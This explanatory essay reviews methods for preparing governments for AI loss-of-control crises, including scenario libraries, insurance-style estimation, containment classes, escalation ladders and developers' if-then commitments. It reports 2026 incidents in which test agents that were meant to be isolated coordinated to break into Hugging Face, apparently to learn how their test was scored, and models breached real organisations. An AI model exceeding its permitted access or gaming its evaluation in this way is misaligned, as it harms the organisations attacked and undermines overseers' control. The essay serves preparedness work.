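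Military staffs work out an enemy's most likely and most dangerous moves partly from its manuals, exercises and equipment. For an AI system outside anyone's control, they would have some test results and whatever its developer knew. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), even the developer may not know much, because developers fit a model's internal structure to data instead of designing it part by part. They therefore have no blueprint from which to predict what it will do in a new setting.

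Referees have a similar problem. The CSIS team could base its rules for a Chinese landing on past landings. A referee who has to decide how much closing a tenth of the world's data centres would slow a swarm of AI agents has no comparable cases to use. He could say 10 per cent or 90 per cent, and nobody could show that he was wrong. Designers can get round this by playing the game twice, once with each figure. If the players make the same decisions both times, the plan doesn't depend on which figure is right.

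Facts about AI also go out of date quickly. In one version of AI 2027's timeline model, the length of task that AI systems can complete starts out doubling every 4.5 months. At that pace, the tasks would be 16 times as long after 18 months, which is how far ahead RAND sets some of its scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues cite the US National Planning Scenarios, written in the mid-2000s, which kept shaping the country's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. They want planners to revisit AI scenarios whenever events reach signposts agreed in advance.

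An admiral can order his own ships to sea, but in an AI failure a government would need models and data centres owned by companies, some of them abroad, and most of the experts it needed would work for those companies. Preparation could partly reduce this difference. Governments have long requisitioned merchant ships and railways in wartime under laws they passed beforehand, and they could pass similar laws for data centres.

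Having to invent the opponent is the hardest problem to fix. A specialist can correct someone who plays a Chinese admiral badly, but no specialist could correct a player who misjudged the goals of the AI agents in Robot Insurgency, because nobody knows what those goals are.

This affects even ideas that seem to transfer easily. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, borrows the escalation ladder from the nuclear strategists Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling. Each step on their ladder shows an enemy more resolve while leaving it a way out. Gruetzemacher says his version is less about signalling and more about keeping the response proportionate and settling who authorises each step. Yet he also expects good preparations to deter an AI system from trying to take control. Deterrence would work only if the system weighed its chances of success, which is another assumption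 about an opponent nobody has yet faced.

Some AI failures would involve no opponent. For example, many AI systems might react to one another so fast that they drained a market or a power grid before anyone could step in. People preparing for such failures can probably learn more from engineers who run grids and stock exchanges than from military planners.

### The incidents of 2026

Planners now have some real cases. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to find out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during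 badly configured tests.

A single incident, like a single run of a game, is enough to show that something can happen. Its dates can also help people who design exercises. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The designers of RAND's exercises made attribution difficult on purpose. A designer who wants attribution to take a week can now cite a real case in which the company running the agents took that long.

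The incidents are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. To turn them into a rate, an analyst would need to know how many similar tests passed without trouble and how many intrusions nobody noticed. He would also need the chance that an incident grows into a catastrophe. If none of five incidents did, that chance could be anywhere from almost zero to 45 per cent, by the same calculation as for runs of a game.

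The July agents were also taking a test of their hacking skills, and an agent that goes too far in such a test may be a poor guide to one that sets out to take over a power grid. The rate keeps changing too, because companies tighten their controls after each incident and then build more capable models.

"Low-probability" no longer fits the smaller incidents, since several happened within months. When applied to a catastrophe, the term has always been a judgement rather than a measurement. Mengesha and colleagues note that some forecasts put extreme AI risks well above 1 in 100,000 a year, the minimum in the older UK method, but those forecasts are also judgements. Calling the risk "unmeasured" would be more accurate and would stop officials from dismissing it because of its label.

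Because the UK register treats AI as a chronic risk, Mengesha and colleagues think the government could currently prepare for a sudden AI crisis only through the review of its own response capabilities. They add that no department is responsible for working out which capabilities such a crisis would need.

### Planning without a probability

Their proposal is meant to fill that gap without estimating likelihoods. It covers four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each has eight scenarios, built from three yes-or-no features. For loss of control, the features are whether access to the AI is concentrated in a few hands, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself.

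Four sets of eight should make 32 scenarios, but Mengesha and colleagues give their library's size as 28 in one place and 29 in another. They tended to choose the more severe scenarios when several fitted the same combination, so the library leans towards bad outcomes.

They then list 65 things a government might need to do, each of them an action applied to a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. Raters put each capability through three gates for each scenario:

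- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for it?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government use it in time without having prepared specially?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?

They also give it one score from one to three for effectiveness and another for externalities, meaning the harm the action itself does. The scales are coarse because a few raters can agree on a rough order more reliably than on fine distinctions.

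A government can then choose a decision rule and count the scenarios in which a capability satisfies it:

| Decision rule | What the capability has to do in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | Help at least partly, at no cost beyond money and effort |
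| Load-bearing | Help at least partly, with no substitute available |
| Worst case | The same as load-bearing, counting only scenarios that threaten human survival |

None of these rules requires estimating a probability. But the name "no-regret" is too strong, as it was with RAND's players, because the rule allows side effects that aren't severe.

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice. Under nearly every rule, coordinating institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top. They suggest that, if a larger study confirmed this, a government could start work before agreeing on how much risk to accept.

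The agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five require the same minimum level of effectiveness and so were likely to produce similar rankings. The "decisive only" rule sets a higher minimum and produced a different ranking. Under that rule, getting institutions to work together counted in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off an AI system already in use counted in 32 per cent, more than anything else.

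In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, so the response would fail if any one of the 12 were missing. If each had a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 would work is 0.9^12, or 28 per cent. Making one of them perfect would raise that chance only to 31 per cent, whereas bringing all 12 up to 99 per cent would raise it to 89 per cent.

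If that is right, a government that can afford only six of the 12 gains nothing in those scenarios, and should perhaps spend the money on biological threats, where the raters found few indispensable capabilities. It would also complicate the usual advice to start with cheap, widely useful capabilities, because those alone would not help in the worst loss-of-control scenarios.

Responses may not be this fragile. Twelve was the highest count for any scenario, and the counts varied about as much within each kind of threat as between kinds. The definition of "necessary" also includes capabilities that other measures depend on, so every step in a long chain may count as necessary. A real response can partly succeed, for example by saving the power grid but not the banks, which a yes-or-no gate can't represent. Mengesha and colleagues say they don't hold the early results strongly.

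The pilot also compared what the scenarios required with what a government could supply without preparation. The gap was 62 per cent for loss of control and 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could handle more of the response. This difference is plausible, since governments have dealt with cyberattacks for decades, but the figures come from the same few raters.

The method can favour some futures over others even though it leaves out probabilities. The team compared its library of scenarios with five possible worlds that the UK government had described for 2030. Every scenario fitted at least two of them, but only 14 per cent fitted "Slow Burn". Someone who expects slow progress could reasonably object that most of the library describes a different world.

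### Pricing disasters that nobody has seen

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It proposes that people write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each one.

Their model is a 2024 request from the US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The programme specified the street corner, date, time and wind direction. No such attack had ever happened, but an insurer could look up which buildings and workers it covered in the affected area and add up the claims.

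For AI, the process would run in rounds:

1. An agency writes one detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates.
5. It publishes the story and the figures.
6. It writes another story and starts again.

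Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. Each round is meant to move one catastrophe from the third group to the second. They worry particularly about the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst disaster on record is the worst that can happen.

In their mathematical model, risk consists of slow, continuous change and sudden jumps, and the process deals only with the jumps. If jumps of type *k* arrive at an average rate of λₖ a year and each costs ξₖ on average, then

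expected loss per year = λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + λ₃ξ₃ + …

An event with a rate λ of 1 in 100 a year and a cost ξ of £10 billion adds λξ, or £100 million, to the total. An analyst who doesn't use the process notices an imagined risk only with probability π, so on average he leaves out (1 − π)λξ. If π is 0.2, he counts an average of £20 million and misses £80 million.

That shortfall is measured against the underwriters' estimate, though, not the true figure. If the real rate is 1 in 1,000 a year, the correct figure is £10 million, so the underwriters are £90 million too high and the careless analyst is only £10 million too high. In the model's first version of estimation error, mistakes in estimated losses average out to zero, so they make the figures noisier but not biased.

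Carpenter and colleagues consider anxious underwriters, whose inflated figures could lead a regulator to ban a technology needlessly. Their main safeguard is to separate the storytellers from the underwriters, so that the underwriters can read each story sceptically and give it a low probability. They show that this separation helps if the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined disaster gets larger, but they assume this condition without testing it.

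The psychological research gives reason to doubt it. Forecasters in Istanbul gave a higher probability to a story with an added cause, and Carpenter and colleagues want their stories rich in causes and detail. Separate teams might reduce an author's attachment to his own story, but the underwriters would still have to read it. Perhaps they should estimate the chance of the general type of disaster before they see the story. That would also help because a bomb at one street corner at 11 o'clock on one Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, and an insurer needs to know the chance of any such bomb in any city.

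The Treasury's request is also a precedent for only half the process, because the Treasury mainly asked insurers to estimate their losses if the bomb went off. That is a conditional claim, and insurers had property records to base it on. Underwriters would have far less data if they had to give a yearly probability for an AI catastrophe.

Carpenter and colleagues list other weaknesses. Their model treats disasters as independent, but several attacks might follow the discovery of one new vulnerability, and a failed power grid could bring down the banks. Storytellers might keep producing variations on disasters they already know. Publishing the stories could help criminals, or an AI system that chose actions nobody had thought to watch for, so some would have to stay secret. They haven't reported a trial of the process, and say that trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

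### Which method to use

The two proposals don't mention each other, but each contains an argument against the other. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the dates experts predict for AI milestones differ by orders of magnitude, so they would probably see an underwriter's figure as one more guess.

Carpenter and colleagues would reply that decisions still have to weigh costs and benefits. Without a probability, a regulator can react to one horrifying story by choosing the most restrictive response available, which they explicitly warn against. The unweighted method has a similar weakness because it counts a far-fetched scenario as much as a likely one.

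Touzet and colleagues think scenarios and estimates are both necessary, because estimates alone leave risks out and scenarios alone can't support real trade-offs. They found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of the remaining risk. AI developers can't yet give such guarantees, because they don't understand their models well enough.

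The two methods suit different decisions. Naming a lead agency costs little and would help in almost any crisis, so a government can do it without asking an underwriter for the odds. Duplicate control systems for the whole electricity grid might cost billions, so a government needs some idea of the odds before buying them. As in the earlier regret example, it may need to know only whether the chance is above or below a certain threshold, which underwriters could judge more reliably than the exact probability.

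### Response plans for a loss of control

Gruetzemacher's plan is among the most specific about what to do after people lose control of an AI system. The first stage, **containment**, stops the system from operating freely by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks or electricity. The second, **threat neutralisation**, removes it. Containment has to last until the system is removed, because a system that survived could start again as soon as the power came back.

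He divides containment into three classes. Class 0 covers local steps, such as isolating one data centre. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by shutting down part of a country's network. Class 2 shuts down infrastructure on a huge scale, including power, and could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

For accidental failures, he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically at a preset level and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading in a crash, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when a reading passes a safety limit. Against a hostile AI system, he prefers steps that officials authorise one at a time and keep in place until they verify that the danger is over.

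He thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm would be catastrophic. The NORAD false alarm supports his view, because an automatic shutdown would not have waited six minutes for officers to check the warning.

The plan is weakest when someone has to use it. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification for later work, yet Class 2 requires very firm evidence and approval at the highest political level. He also gives no method for telling an accident from an attack, although the choice between circuit breakers and escalation depends on that distinction.

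His suggested threshold could cause delay as well. He proposes that a class of containment is justified once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the containment would. Suppose a network shutdown would cost £50 billion, and an incident has done £1 billion of damage, with the total doubling every day. The total passes the threshold on the sixth day, at £64 billion, by which time the system may be much harder to contain. A minister should compare the cost of the shutdown with the damage still to come, and work back from that comparison to a decision point.

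Other plans focus on preparation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which Gruetzemacher considers more specific than earlier plans, combines emergency response with threat modelling, rules for deployment, testing and monitoring. It aims to keep a vulnerable society from ever losing control. Gruetzemacher says a RAND outline from October 2025 deals mainly with the institutions a response would need. Somani and colleagues ask AI developers to write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly.

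These documents are closer to a commander's estimate than to an operation plan, as American military doctrine defines those terms. They compare options and describe stages, but they don't tell a duty officer whom to call.

| Plan | What triggers it | Who acts | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' if-then commitments | A model reaches a set level of dangerous capability | The developer | OpenAI has paused some work on a model |
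| Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers | An automatic limit | Companies, national regulators and international bodies | Stock exchanges, power grids and reactors use similar devices |
| Gruetzemacher's escalation ladder | Officials' judgement of the damage | Higher levels of government at each step | He says it needs much more work before anyone could use it |
| The protocols Somani and colleagues recommend | Thresholds that developers still have to agree | Developers, with reports to government | They recommend regular exercises |

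RAND's Robot Insurgency comes closest to a rehearsal for the government side, but its players had no plan to test, and at the end they asked for one.

### If-then commitments

Several AI companies have adopted if-then commitments, under which the company will take certain safety measures if a model shows a certain dangerous capability. These contingency plans have the advantage of not requiring a forecast of when a model will be able to help someone make a biological weapon. The company only has to keep testing for that ability and know what it will do if it finds it.

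The tests have to come often enough, and companies have chosen different intervals. They set these by effective compute, which measures the resources behind a model and also counts more efficient methods. According to a comparison by Hastings-Woodhouse in September 2025, OpenAI ran its evaluations each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic each time it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold.

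Some thresholds were also vague. Anthropic had not yet said which capabilities would put a model in its next safety level, which it expected to reach within two years. xAI had named the tests it would use, but not the scores that would trigger a response. Mengesha and colleagues found in 2026 that thresholds still differed widely between companies and that outsiders could not reliably confirm whether a model had crossed one.

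Competition can also weaken the "then" in an if-then plan. Under the version of its policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026, any slowdown depends on rivals taking measures that Anthropic can verify. The company can reasonably argue that stopping alone might only let a less careful developer take the lead. But a plan that takes effect only if competitors cooperate is much less dependable in an emergency.

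Such a commitment also covers only the company's share of the response. California has required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these laws assume somebody in government can work out what happened, contain it and repair the damage.

In August 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety policy. The company paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI judged the evidence and chose the response itself. A government could rehearse its own part by starting an exercise from the same condition. A company calls to say that it can't rule out the highest level of danger, and officials have to find out who takes the call, who can check the claim and what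 they have the power to order.
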